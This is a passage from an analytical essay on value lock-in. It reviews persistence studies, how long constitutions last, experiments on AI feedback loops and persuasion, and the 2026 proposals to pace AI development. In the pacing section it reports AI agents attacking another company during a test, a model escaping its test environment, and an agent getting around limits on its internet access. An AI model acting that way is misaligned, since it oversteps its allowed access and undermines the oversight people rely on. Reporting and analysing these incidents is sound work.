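The most striking comparison, a sixfold difference in pogroms in the 1920s, depends on very few events. Of the 232 towns with a medieval pogrom, 19 had another in the 1920s, compared with one of the 88 towns without. If two more of those 88 had seen violence, the ratio would have been 2.4. More than nine in ten towns with a medieval pogrom had none in the 1920s, and a town's medieval history, population and religious make-up together explain only about 5 per cent of the variation. Even if the effect is real, it is a slightly higher chance of violence six hundred years later, whereas lock-in would mean that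 almost no other outcome was likely.

Two other well-known studies make similar claims about larger areas. In *The Slave Trade and the Origins of Mistrust in Africa* (2011), Nathan Nunn and Leonard Wantchekon combined survey answers about trust with records of how many people slave traders took from each ethnic group. They found that members of the groups that lost the most people trust their relatives, neighbours and local governments less today. Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn argue in *On the Origins of Gender Roles* (2013) that men did more of the farm work in societies that used the plough, because upper-body strength was an advantage in ploughing. In countries whose people descend from those societies, fewer women work outside the home and attitudes to women are less equal.

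### Why neighbouring places can mislead

Places near each other tend to be alike. If two neighbouring villages share a religion, a dialect and a landlord, counting them as separate evidence makes any pattern look more certain than it is. *Understanding Persistence* (Kelly, 2020) accounted for broad geographical trends in 25 studies and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half.

Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, use simulated data to show how similarities between nearby places can make unrelated past and present conditions look linked. They scattered 250 imaginary towns over a map and gave each town two random numbers, one for the past and one for the present. The two sets of numbers were unrelated, but within each set, nearby towns had similar values. A standard test should give a false positive in about 5 per cent of such cases, but it gave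 one in 38 per cent. In 8 per cent, the apparent link was so strong that it would hardly ever occur by chance if the towns were independent of one another.

Conley and Kelly then re-ran one leading calculation from each of 30 published studies. They removed broad geographical trends and compared a few large regions, usually four, in place of hundreds of supposedly independent locations. Only two of the 30 results remained significant at the usual 5 per cent level. For the three studies described above, the table gives the p-value, the probability of finding so strong a link by chance if none existed:

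| Study | Observations | p-value with the original method | p-value after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medieval pogroms and later antisemitism | 320 towns | 0.012 | 0.07 |
| Slave trade and mistrust | 17,644 survey responses | Below 0.001 | 0.58 |
| Plough and gender roles | 139 countries | Below 0.001 | 0.18 |

The pogrom study does better than most of the 30, with one of the four lowest p-values. The link between the slave trade and mistrust looks much weaker than before, at least in the calculation that Conley and Kelly repeated.

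But a high p-value does not show that an effect is absent. With only four regions to compare, the test could easily miss a real effect. Conley and Kelly say that the legacies of history may be overwhelming or trivial, and that "we just cannot tell with the data at hand". In some of the original evidence, Alesina, Giuliano and Nunn compared children of immigrants who had grown up in the same country, and found differences that matched their parents' countries of origin. This comparison removes the influence of where people live now, though the countries their parents left may still resemble neighbouring countries.

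In *Persistence*, a survey of the field, Voth accepts that researchers sometimes misidentify causes or search for significant results, but he questions the recent critiques and concludes that persistence is real. He thinks the most useful work now would be on how it happens and when it breaks down. He also takes the statistical problem seriously, and with Becker and Boll he wrote *Spatial Unit Roots in Regressions* (2025), a guide to detecting and correcting one form of it.

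Guinnane and Hoffman (2025), in *Persistence and Historical Evidence*, find that a few extreme towns produce the pogrom study's result for Nazi votes. Fourteen of the 16 towns that fit the calculation worst were in Bavaria. When they use a method based on the median, which gives extreme cases little weight, the effect of a medieval pogrom on the Nazi vote falls from 1.4 percentage points to 0.3 and is no longer significant. Only the link to attacks on synagogues in 1938 survives their statistical checks, and they dispute it on historical grounds. They think lasting regional differences in politics and religion are a more promising explanation, which would also be a kind of persistence, but not of medieval antisemitism.

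In *Reply to Guinnane and Hoffman*, which answers a 2023 version of this critique, Voigtländer and Voth accuse their critics of "reverse p-hacking", or trying one method after another until a result stops being significant. They say that leaving out Bavaria barely changes their results. Their own figures support this for attacks on synagogues, where the effect rises slightly from 12.4 to 13.5 percentage points, but not for the Nazi vote, where the effect falls by half. The evidence from the 1938 synagogue attacks therefore looks firmer than the evidence from elections.

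Joseph Francis later recoded the historical sources with large language models and argued that the original results depended on doubtful coding choices. In *Persistence Perpetuated, Response to Joseph Francis*, Voigtländer and Voth (2026) reply that he changed about 8 per cent of the codings, many of them mistakenly. They say that most individual results and their combined measure of antisemitism remain significant even with his data. If their account is right, coding errors are a smaller problem for the study than the extreme towns in Bavaria.

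### How long constitutions last

Unlike the German towns, which had no plan to preserve their prejudices, the people who write constitutions usually want their rules to last, and they make those rules harder to change than ordinary laws. But Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, in *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (2009), find that only half of national constitutions survive for more than nineteen years. By coincidence, Thomas Jefferson, who thought the dead should not rule the living, had proposed that no constitution should last longer than nineteen years.

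If constitutions failed at a constant rate, a median of nineteen years would mean that about 3.6 per cent fail each year and only about 2.6 per cent last a century, but they seem to be especially likely to fail in their early years. Ginsburg speaks of "a lot of infant mortality" in the University of Illinois' *Well-Constituted Constitutions* (2007), which reports early figures from the same project. The roughly 760 constitutions it covers lasted 16 years on average, with averages of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. The American constitution, in force since 1789, has lasted far longer than most. *Book Review* (2009), a review of the three researchers' book, suggests that the many short-lived constitutions of Haiti and the Dominican Republic pull the average down. They would have much less effect on the median.

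*The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) identifies ambitious leaders as a principal threat to constitutions and finds that wars and other crises also destabilise them. Their book adds that good design can substantially lower the risk. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman think AGI could remove these threats, along with other causes of change.

The lifespan of a constitution is a poor measure of how long values last, though. A dictator can replace the constitution and keep every policy that matters to him. A constitution can also outlast the values of the people who wrote it. The US Constitution protected slavery for more than seventy years and has prohibited it since an amendment in 1865. The figures show that formal rules seldom last unless people want to keep them. They are much weaker evidence about a society like the second imaginary country, where the constitution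 was easy to change but nobody wanted to change it.

They also cannot show whether a regime could last a million years. If 760 constitutions lasted an average of 16 years, they provide about 12,000 years of data. Even if none had failed, researchers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that the yearly risk of failure was below about 1 in 4,000. That limit is more than 300 times the yearly risk that would give a regime an even chance of lasting a million years.

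### Whether growth loosens values

Acceleration might affect people's values as well as when somebody can lock them in. In *The Moral Consequences of Economic Growth* (2005), the economist Benjamin Friedman argues that societies become more tolerant, fair and democratic when most people's living standards are rising. People judge how well they are doing partly against their own past and partly against their neighbours. He thinks that people who are clearly better off than before worry less about keeping ahead of others and find it easier to share opportunities with them, while stagnation has the opposite effect. Friedman draws his evidence mainly from the histories of the United States, Britain, France and Germany. He acknowledges the Great Depression as a large exception, because American politics became more generous in many ways as incomes collapsed.

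Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel give the level of wealth a larger role. Their *Modernization, Cultural Change, and Democracy* (2005) uses the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about religion, family, politics and trust. They argue that people who grow up feeling secure give more weight to freedom and self-expression than those who grow up worrying about survival. Because people form many of their values when young, a society's values change largely as younger generations replace older ones. They also find that countries' values change as they get richer, but that countries with a shared religious or political past keep distinctive values.

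The two theories predict different effects from a one-year advancement. If tolerance depends on the speed of growth, an advancement might bring a short period of greater tolerance, until growth returned to normal. If it depends on security in childhood, the benefit would last longer but take decades to appear. If a lock-in happened before then, faster growth would have brought the technology forward, but most of the change in values would come too late. The generational part of the theory would also no longer apply if the people in power stopped aging.

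Critics doubt that wealth is the cause. *Income and Democracy* (2008), by Daron Acemoglu, Simon Johnson, James Robinson and Pierre Yared, finds that richer countries are more democratic, but that the link disappears after controlling for lasting differences between countries. Something in a country's distant past may have made it both rich and democratic. This result concerns political systems, so citizens' values might still change with income. José Alemán and Dwayne Woods (2016) question whether the World Values Survey can measure that change, because its questions about values do not seem to measure the same thing in every country. Kelly's concern also applies, since rich and tolerant countries are often neighbours.

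The German towns provide a more direct comparison, though only for one prejudice. Voigtländer and Voth found a much weaker link between medieval and modern antisemitism in cities that grew quickly after 1750. The link was also weaker in the Hanseatic League, a group of northern trading cities, and in southern cities that were more open to trade. Voigtländer and Voth attribute part of this to migration. Most towns in the study were small, with little immigration and few marriages to outsiders, while growing cities attracted newcomers who had not inherited the local antisemitism.

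This favours the view that growth loosens values, but growth can also create resentment. Some historians cited by Voigtländer and Voth argue that modernisation increased antisemitism, because Jews' new rights and opportunities made other people fear for their own status. And if the old hatreds weakened because newcomers arrived, growth that did not require anyone to move might not weaken them. AGI could produce such growth, since a town could become much richer without needing workers from elsewhere.

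If a lock-in could last only about as long as the effects in these studies, it would give little reason to reject the original policy. Even if the resulting regime made six centuries worthless, the policy would have to raise the probability of lock-in by about 0.17 percentage points to break even, and it adds only 0.1. A lingering prejudice destroys only a small fraction of a society's value. But the towns also offer some support for the claim that future institutions could avoid whatever wore down earlier ones. Hostility persisted most where few outsiders arrived, and a regime able to control movement and trade could create those conditions deliberately.

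## Experiments on whether AI systems narrow or fix values

In the German towns, people presumably learned old prejudices from parents and neighbours. Many people now also discuss their opinions with chatbots, which run on large language models (LLMs), AI systems trained on enormous amounts of human writing to produce text. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) suggest in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* that this could entrench beliefs without any ruler planning it. Models learn from what people write and prefer, people adopt some of what they read in the models' answers, and developers train later models on what those people then write. An opinion that was only slightly more common at the start could become more common with each cycle.

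Qiu and his co-authors use "lock-in" to mean the irreversible entrenchment of any belief, factual or moral, which is broader than value lock-in. Their mathematical model is about a factual question.

### Counting the same evidence twice

In the model, a group of people try to estimate an unknown number. In each round, everyone takes a new, slightly inaccurate measurement, reports an estimate to a single AI system and receives its summary of all the estimates. People treat the summary as independent evidence, although it already includes their own reports. They therefore count their own evidence twice and report the resulting estimates to the AI, which includes them in its next summary.

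Suppose there are N − 1 people. Let λ1 be the weight the AI gives to each person's estimate, and λ2 the weight each person gives to the AI's. (These weights have nothing to do with the loss fraction λ.) If the AI becomes one unit more confident, each person becomes λ2 units more confident, and the AI then gains λ1λ2 units from each of them. One unit of confidence has therefore turned into

(N − 1)λ1λ2

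If this is below 1, the feedback dies out and the group converges on the true number. If it is above 1, confidence grows exponentially while real measurements accumulate at a steady rate. Early measurements then outweigh everything people learn later, and the group is certain to settle on a wrong answer. With 100 people, weights slightly above 0.1 are enough to push it above 1. Qiu and colleagues add that very large groups do not automatically exceed 1, because people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight.

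The result shows that the group will be wrong, but not by how much. Since the measurements are right on average, the final belief may be very close to the truth. With 100 people and a product of 1.1, the error is only about 2 per cent of the typical error in one measurement. The loop would do more harm if everyone started with the same mistake and would have corrected it later without the loop, because by then new evidence would barely change their beliefs.

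The lock-in would also be permanent only if something kept people's trust in the AI high. If people start giving the AI less weight and the product falls below 1, the false confidence fades and new measurements bring the group back to the truth.

### LLMs in place of people

Qiu and colleagues also simulated the loop with opinions in ordinary language. They used a small LLM, GPT-4.1-Nano, to play 100 people and the authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit forum where users invite others to change their minds, and included whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round, the authority read and summarised everyone's opinions, and the simulated people then revised their own. Another model scored each opinion from 0 to 1. Opinions on all four topics converged near one end of the scale, at about 0.1 or 0.9. The average score on whether people would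 remember the American judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg as a failure for not retiring rose from about 0.5 to 0.9 over 200 rounds.

Real people may be harder to move than simulated ones. *Can LLMs Emulate Human Belief Dynamics?* (2026) reports that people change their beliefs less than the LLMs imitating them do. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with 391 people in Britain who read Reddit comments and then updated their opinions. Five of the models showed no systematic bias, but only when the researchers supplied each person's real starting opinion. Qiu and colleagues took their starting opinions from Reddit, but after the first round each simulated opinion depended on earlier simulated opinions, so even small errors could build up over 200 rounds. Their simulated people also never encountered new evidence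 about the topic, which might have moved some of them back toward their earlier opinions.

### A year of real conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for the loop outside a simulation by analysing WildChat, a collection of 837,989 conversations between 167,062 people and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 models, held through a third-party website. They extracted the concepts in each conversation, arranged them in a tree of related ideas and selected those about morality, politics or religion. Their main measure of diversity ranges from 0, when all the concepts are identical, to 1, when they are all unrelated.

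Over the year, users' messages about these subjects became less diverse with GPT-4 but more diverse with GPT-3.5, and both changes were statistically significant. More strikingly, the trend on the main measure turned downward at all three dates in the data when the website switched to a new version of a model. These abrupt changes might be effects of the new versions, since most other influences on users would change gradually. Other measures mostly agreed with the main one for two of the switches, but the evidence for the third was mixed.

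The same users might not have been present before and after each switch, so Qiu and colleagues also followed the most active 1 per cent of users. All six measures of diversity fell after version changes, but only two fell significantly, each by about 0.1 per new version. The units appear to be standard deviations, which would make this a small effect.

The data record only what people typed, which can change when their beliefs do not. A priest who finds that GPT-4 writes good sermons, for example, may ask for more of them without any change in faith. Qiu and colleagues are not certain why diversity fell, and they call their results early-stage evidence. A year is also too short for changed opinions to pass through several generations of training data, so the study could at most detect the beginning of a feedback loop. Diversity rose among GPT-3.5 users, so it does not always fall, and any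 fall over a few months could reverse.

### How long AI persuasion lasts

The loop requires people to adopt some of what models tell them, and experiments have tested this more directly. Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023), in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some had a writing assistant that favoured one side. The assistant changed the opinions they expressed in their posts and their answers to a later survey.

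Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer systems with skilled people. Across four experiments, 6,923 participants each chatted by text with an AI system or a human persuader, or had a non-political conversation with ChatGPT as a control. In the first three experiments, the persuaders argued for positions on British policy. These are the average changes in agreement on a 100-point scale, relative to the control:

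| Persuader | Change in agreement |
|---|---|
| Randomly chosen members of the public | 4.7 points |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 points |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 points |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 points |
| Elite debaters after coaching with the AI | 9.7 points |
| AI | About 13 points |

Among people who initially opposed the position, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent for the human groups. Much of the AI's advantage seems to come from how much it can write. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited it to human speed and message length, it did no better than the coached debaters. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, so an AI could spread mistakes just as easily.

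Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. Among the 2,782 who answered the policy questions a second time, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, too small to distinguish from zero. In a separate experiment, AI persuaded people to give much more of a £1 bonus to charity than professional canvassers did, but about four and a half months later neither had a detectable effect on a new donation.

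A single conversation is therefore a poor way to make anyone's opinion permanent. But repeated conversations could renew the effect before it fades, and many people use chatbots every week. If the effect on policy opinions faded at a constant rate, it would halve roughly every three and a half months, so occasional reminders might preserve much of it. Hackenburg and colleagues leave open whether repeated conversations would do this. They also point out that even if everyone had equal access to the AI, the companies supplying it could gain influence by deciding which positions it argues for.

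### When AI broadens opinions

Persuasion makes opinions more alike only if it pushes people in the same direction. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), 83 people discussed a topic with a chatbot that opposed their view, supported it or gave both sides. Of the people who used the opposing chatbot, 59 per cent changed their opinions, compared with 33 per cent for the supportive one and 31 per cent for the balanced one. Only the difference between the opposing and balanced chatbots was statistically significant, and each group had fewer than 30 people. Still, a chatbot that disagrees with people could lead them to change opinions they might otherwise have kept.

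AI might also make people more willing to listen to their opponents. *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity* (2026) describes an experiment in which some participants spent five minutes asking a chatbot playing a typical Republican about environmental policy. The comparison group debated a chatbot about whether cats or dogs are better. Talking to the simulated Republican reduced hostility across party lines.

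*AI-Mediated Communication Can Reduce Opinion-Based Network Segregation* (2025) examines AI that suggests messages for people to send one another. It reports that these suggestions can reduce people's tendency to talk only to those who agree with them. But participants who used more suggestions were not surrounded by a wider range of opinions than those who used fewer. The benefit may therefore depend on how the whole group communicates, which a study of isolated users would not detect.

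Experiments on creative work also give mixed results. *AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (2026) summarises earlier work in which ChatGPT helped individuals write more creative stories but made the stories more alike. Brainstorming with an LLM also produced a narrower range of ideas. But *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas* (2024) reports that people thinking of new uses for everyday objects produced a more diverse collection of ideas when they saw AI-generated examples mixed with human ones, though the ideas were no more creative on average.

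The way people use AI may explain some of this disagreement. An AI that contributes one idea among many adds variety, while one that helps everyone write a story may lead them all towards the same plot. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* (2026) found that AI assistance made essays better but also more similar in some aspects of structure. The same model made essays more varied when it was given different instructions. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) summarizes earlier experiments in which groups of only AI systems lost diversity as they revised stories, while groups that included people balanced creativity and diversity better. None of this shows that people's values changed, since someone with unusual moral views can still write a conventional story.

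### Whether different models give the same answers

If every company's model favoured the same ideas, people could not restore variety by switching models. *Artificial Hivemind* (Jiang, Chai and colleagues, 2025) tested more than 70 models on 100 open-ended requests and scored how similar their answers were, with 1 meaning essentially the same. The average similarity between different models' answers to the same request was 0.71 to 0.82, compared with 0.1 to 0.2 for answers to unrelated requests. When the researchers asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most answers compared it to a river.

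Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, reply that any two sensible answers to the same question will look similar by this measure. They found that, in the original data, answers to the same request that expressed different ideas had a typical similarity of about 0.7, and 20 to 32 per cent of pairs scored above 0.8. Jiang and colleagues reported that 61 per cent of all pairs scored above 0.8 in a test meant to encourage variety. Some excess similarity remains, but much less than the comparison with unrelated answers suggests.

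Neither study shows whether people would give more varied answers than LLMs. The river is an ancient metaphor for time, so a model that uses it may be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers for comparison but suspected that LLMs had written most of them. They found that rewording a request could reduce the share of classifiable answers expressing the most common idea from 48 to about 35 per cent, but the number of distinct ideas did not increase significantly.

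Similarity in values matters more for lock-in than similarity in metaphors. *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026) gave ten models 3,000 everyday dilemmas and measured how much weight their choices gave to each of ten values. The resulting profiles were almost identical, with correlations of 0.99 to 1.00 between every pair of models, while 47 human participants differed much more from one another. But the correlations compare averages, so two models could give kindness the same overall weight and still disagree about which situations call for it. The models' profiles also ranked the values in much the same order as people's did, so the models had not converged on priorities alien to humans.

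*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) also finds that LLMs' values cluster tightly at the edge of the human range, and describes them as narrower than those of any human population. Smaller, open-source models were more scattered. If this pattern holds in general, competition between the leading AI companies may preserve less variety in values than their number suggests. Developers could still train their next models differently, so the pattern does not show that those values are fixed. *The Lock-In Phase Hypothesis* (2025) predicts that models' preferences will become harder to change as their abilities grow, but it proposes tests of this and does not establish it.

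### Where faster progress would matter

None of these studies varies the pace of technological progress, so they cannot show whether getting the same AI a year earlier would make lock-in more likely. In the model from Qiu and colleagues, the condition for lock-in contains no term for speed. If technology and people's habits of checking its output both arrive a year earlier, the loop starts sooner but the outcome is the same.

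The outcome might be different if people get the technology before they develop habits for using it. Suppose 100 people give the AI a weight of 0.12 at first, then reduce it to 0.08 once they realise that it is repeating their own opinions. If the AI gives each person a weight of 0.1, the product of the two weights and the number of people falls from 1.2 to 0.8. An extra year of excessive trust makes the group overconfident for longer, but its beliefs still recover. The damage would be permanent only if people made an irreversible choice during that year, such as giving a government powers that nobody could later take away.

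Developers might also weaken the loop without slowing AI down, which would be a form of differential development. *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops* (2026) tests models trained to track the original source of each report, so that they do not count ten people repeating one claim as ten pieces of evidence. Over three rounds of simulated feedback, this training reduced several measures of error by an average of 65 to 77 per cent in one family of models and 79 to 91 per cent in another. The people repeating the claims were also simulated, so the test does not show whether real users would get better at recognising their own opinions when an AI repeats them.

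## Decisions about pace and power

In September 2026 Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, the developer of the Claude AI models, called on AI companies to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argues that companies could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong by taking "an extra year or two" before their models reach critical levels of capability and spending it on alignment. Under his proposal, they would continue training models but take enough time to make each one safe and to let outsiders check it.

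His plan has three steps, which need not come in strict order. Companies would give independent evaluators roughly the same access as employees, and Anthropic immediately committed to doing so. Companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress. Democratic governments would then try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones.

Two developments convinced Amodei. AI had begun to help build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement. And in July, a large group of OpenAI's agents, AI systems that act on their own, had attacked another company, Hugging Face, during a test. Amodei fears that within six to twelve months a more capable group of agents could take over much of the internet. Losing control of AI in this way could lock in the AI's values, but would not necessarily do so. His view that society needs time to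 deliberate about how people use the technology is closer to the usual worry about lock-in.

More than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies had asked for something more modest in July, when they signed a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They urged the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (quoted in MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). Nolan (2026), in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*, describes these as tools for slowing AI down if that ever becomes necessary.

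The letter therefore causes no delay unless somebody uses the tools. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argues that without this groundwork governments will either fail to coordinate or have to do it by much worse means. This gives even someone who worries mainly about lock-in a good reason to prepare, because a government improvising controls over AI in an emergency would probably give a few officials more power than a treaty drafted in advance would.

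### Waiting periods, caps and pauses

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) followed in November with an outline for legislation. It includes a waiting period, which Amodei suggests should last 60 to 90 days, during which a company could not use a much more capable new model to improve future models. Anthropic adopted a 14-day waiting period for itself and delayed the start of pretraining, the first main stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

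These measures delay AI by less than their lengths suggest, because other research continues. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates the effects with a forecasting model from the AI Futures Project. If companies applied the 60-to-90-day wait to every improvement from January 2027, AI able to do nearly all white-collar work would arrive about three and a half to five months later. Fourteen-day waits throughout the period of rapid progress would delay it by about four weeks. The six-week pretraining delay would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates this effect. These figures are medians of very wide ranges.

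Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the 14-day wait so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. He optimistically assumes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of rapid self-improvement from a critical level of capability, in which case the waits would total 84 days.

Outsiders also cannot check the pretraining delay because only Anthropic knows when it originally planned to start, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. But the prospectus for Anthropic's October share offering reports a delay of more than a month, and a false statement there would carry legal risk, so even a sceptic can accept that the company delayed something.

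OpenAI made a different proposal on the same day in November. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, wants limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence can be, with the limits rising as confidence in safety grows. He says such limits must ensure that "people remain in control of the future" (Landymore, 2026, *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*). Of the reasons company leaders gave for slowing down, keeping people in control is the closest to preventing lock-in.

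A cap on AI ability would do more to stop AI systems from taking power than to stop people from using AI to take it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that lock-in would be feasible even with AI of only human ability, which a cap set above that level would allow. The cap would also be hard to define. One possible measure is perplexity, or how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist admits that it is difficult to compare between companies and misses some of the gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic之后，OpenAI也呼吁给AI发展“踩刹车”* (2026).

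OpenAI's training pauses earlier in the year had other causes. In August, it paused for two weeks one kind of training on models it meant to release, and kept its largest planned training run on hold. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) connects this to an unreleased model's escape from its test environment. OpenAI said it needed time to secure its research systems and monitor them better (PYMNTS, *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas*). It paused its most capable models again in September after more incidents, including one in which an agent got around limits on its internet access. Anthropic says no incident prompted its own delay.

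A company that repairs its systems after a security failure knows roughly when it has finished, but it would have no comparable way to know that the world had become safe from permanent tyranny. The pauses after incidents show that companies will give up some speed for safety, but they are weak evidence that anyone would give up two years to prevent a lock-in.

### The price of a two-year delay

By the break-even formula, δt/(λτ), a two-year delay is worth having if it lowers the probability of lock-in by more than 4 in a million, assuming that half the value of a million-year future is at stake. If the danger is a regime that stops progress for a century and then collapses, the delay has to lower its probability by 2 percentage points. The same calculation for Lifland's estimates gives:

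| Measure | Delay to advanced AI | Reduction needed in permanent lock-in | Reduction needed in century-long regime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei's extra time, at its longest | 2 years | 4 in a million | 2 percentage points |
| Waits of 60 to 90 days, required by law | 3.5 to 5 months | 0.6 to 0.8 in a million | 0.3 to 0.4 points |
| Waits of 14 days | About 4 weeks | 0.15 in a million | 0.08 points |
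| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days | 0.01 to 0.02 in a million | Under 0.01 points |

In the table, a delay to AI counts as a delay to all progress. This overstates the loss, because people would still invent other things during the delay.

In the earlier rough model, the probability of lock-in was 20 per cent if nobody created an adequate safeguard before AGI. For a regime lasting a century, taking two more years to reach AGI would be worthwhile if that gave at least a 10 per cent chance of creating the safeguard. For a permanent lock-in, a chance of 1 in 50,000 would be enough.

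Amodei thinks extra time has become much more useful. He says slowing down in 2023 to work on alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria, because models then could not act coherently or deceive anyone to a significant degree. This strengthens the case for delay now, but only where the missing safeguard is technical. Courts and parliaments did not need better models to prepare, and they might waste the next two years as easily as they wasted the last three.

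Delay is much harder to justify if only people alive today count. Under the assumptions used earlier for a lock-in that halves the quality of life, a two-year delay would have to reduce the probability of that lock-in by about 9 percentage points to be worthwhile, or by 2.6 points at the actual death rate. About 124 million people would die in those two years, many of them from diseases that advanced AI might have cured. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later.

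### How slowing down could entrench power

These calculations assume that a delay lowers the risk. Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* lists many ways a pause could do harm, several of which would raise the risk of lock-in. Governments might build a powerful apparatus to enforce the pause and become more totalitarian. If they exempted national security, AI work would shift to the armed forces, with less democratic oversight and a greater danger of coups. Work might also move to less scrupulous developers or less cooperative states.

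A pause could also make later progress more abrupt. If computer chips and algorithms kept improving while nobody trained larger models, developers could make a sudden leap when the pause ended. The first to do so might gain an advantage that would have been impossible under steady progress.

Some of these dangers depend on who pauses. Bostrom is least worried about a leading developer that uses some of its lead to take extra precautions, since this needs no enforcement and ends when a competitor catches up. Anthropic's six-week delay is roughly this kind of pause. But according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), Amodei says that American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. Those leads are too short for any company to fit a two-year pause within them.

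A longer delay therefore needs governments. A moratorium in one country could achieve this, but it risks bureaucracy, militarisation and coups. An international ban with good inspection might avoid a secret military race, but if the ban became permanent, development could not continue anywhere. That could amount to permanent stagnation in Bostrom's older classification of existential risks.

Bostrom describes how the launch of superintelligence might be delayed endlessly without anyone intending it. People who dread the launch might postpone it each time the date came round, just as a swimmer who has resolved to get into cold water can keep deciding to wait a little longer. Or the decision might always belong to healthy middle-aged people, who can wait for decades, and by the time they grow old a new group with the same interests will have replaced them. Bostrom expects competition to prevent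 endless delay in most cases. It would be less likely to do so under a dominant power or an international body with wide discretion.

Critics of the 2026 proposals raise similar fears. Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video company, complains in Freedom Bunker that Amodei says a lot about aligning AI but doesn't address how to align the officials who could shut it down. He also expects large companies to write the rules and keep newcomers out. Altman shares part of this concern. According to Inc. Russia, he said the hard part was finding a way to slow down that would neither let the largest developers close the market nor look like collusion.

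Amodei also wants any slowdown to preserve the American lead over China. He supports limits on exports of advanced chips, as The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains. From Beijing, this looks like a plan to decide who will hold power. Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, quotes the Chinese newspaper *Global Times*, which accused Amodei of trying to "uphold Washington's monopolistic hegemony". President Trump refused to slow down on the grounds that whoever wins AI wins.

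If the future is long, the chance of such a backfire matters far more than the lost time. If a two-year pause has a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing a permanent regime, the same risk the original policy added, the expected loss over a million-year future is again 500 years' worth of value, compared with two years' worth from the delay. To be worthwhile, the pause would have to lower the risk of other equally bad lock-ins by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. An opponent of the pause who cares about the long term should therefore focus more on who will enforce it than on delayed medicines.

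### Replies to the case against slowing down

A supporter of a pause can reply that development without one also concentrates power if a small lead proves decisive, and that nobody would have voted for that either. The comparison should be between the power a regulator would gain and the power a winner would gain without regulation. An agency that can block a training run has less power than a government with a loyal army of AI systems, though the agency might help such a government by disabling its competitors.

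Much also depends on the regulator's powers. Amodei wants the government to be able to block dangerous models, but only through a defined process that prevents arbitrary or secret decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgements while the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still give governments this power, because he trusts companies even less to weigh the risks of their own work.

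Less careful rivals are a harder problem. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (thezvi) objects that this reason applies only to a pause by one side. He wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included everybody.

Lifland thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than America's lead, so slowing down at home would not be enough. He wants America to pause AI research as soon as possible to show China that it is serious, then try very hard to negotiate. If China were determined to race regardless, America would resume, as slowly as it could without losing. This fallback answers the charge of naivety, but a government that has promised to resume if talks fail has an incentive to declare them a failure.

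In Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*, MacAskill gives reasons why rivals might agree to limit their pace. Powerful leaders have little reason to gamble on an economy that doubles every six months, since it could overturn their position. Each country would probably discover before long if the other cheated, and could then speed up too, so cheating would bring only a temporary gain. But a temporary gain might be enough, because at the fastest rates of progress a few months of secret work could put one side out of reach, and software research is easy to hide. New power stations and chip factories are much easier to see, so a limit on those might hold even if a limit on research would not.

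### Safeguards against AI-enabled coups

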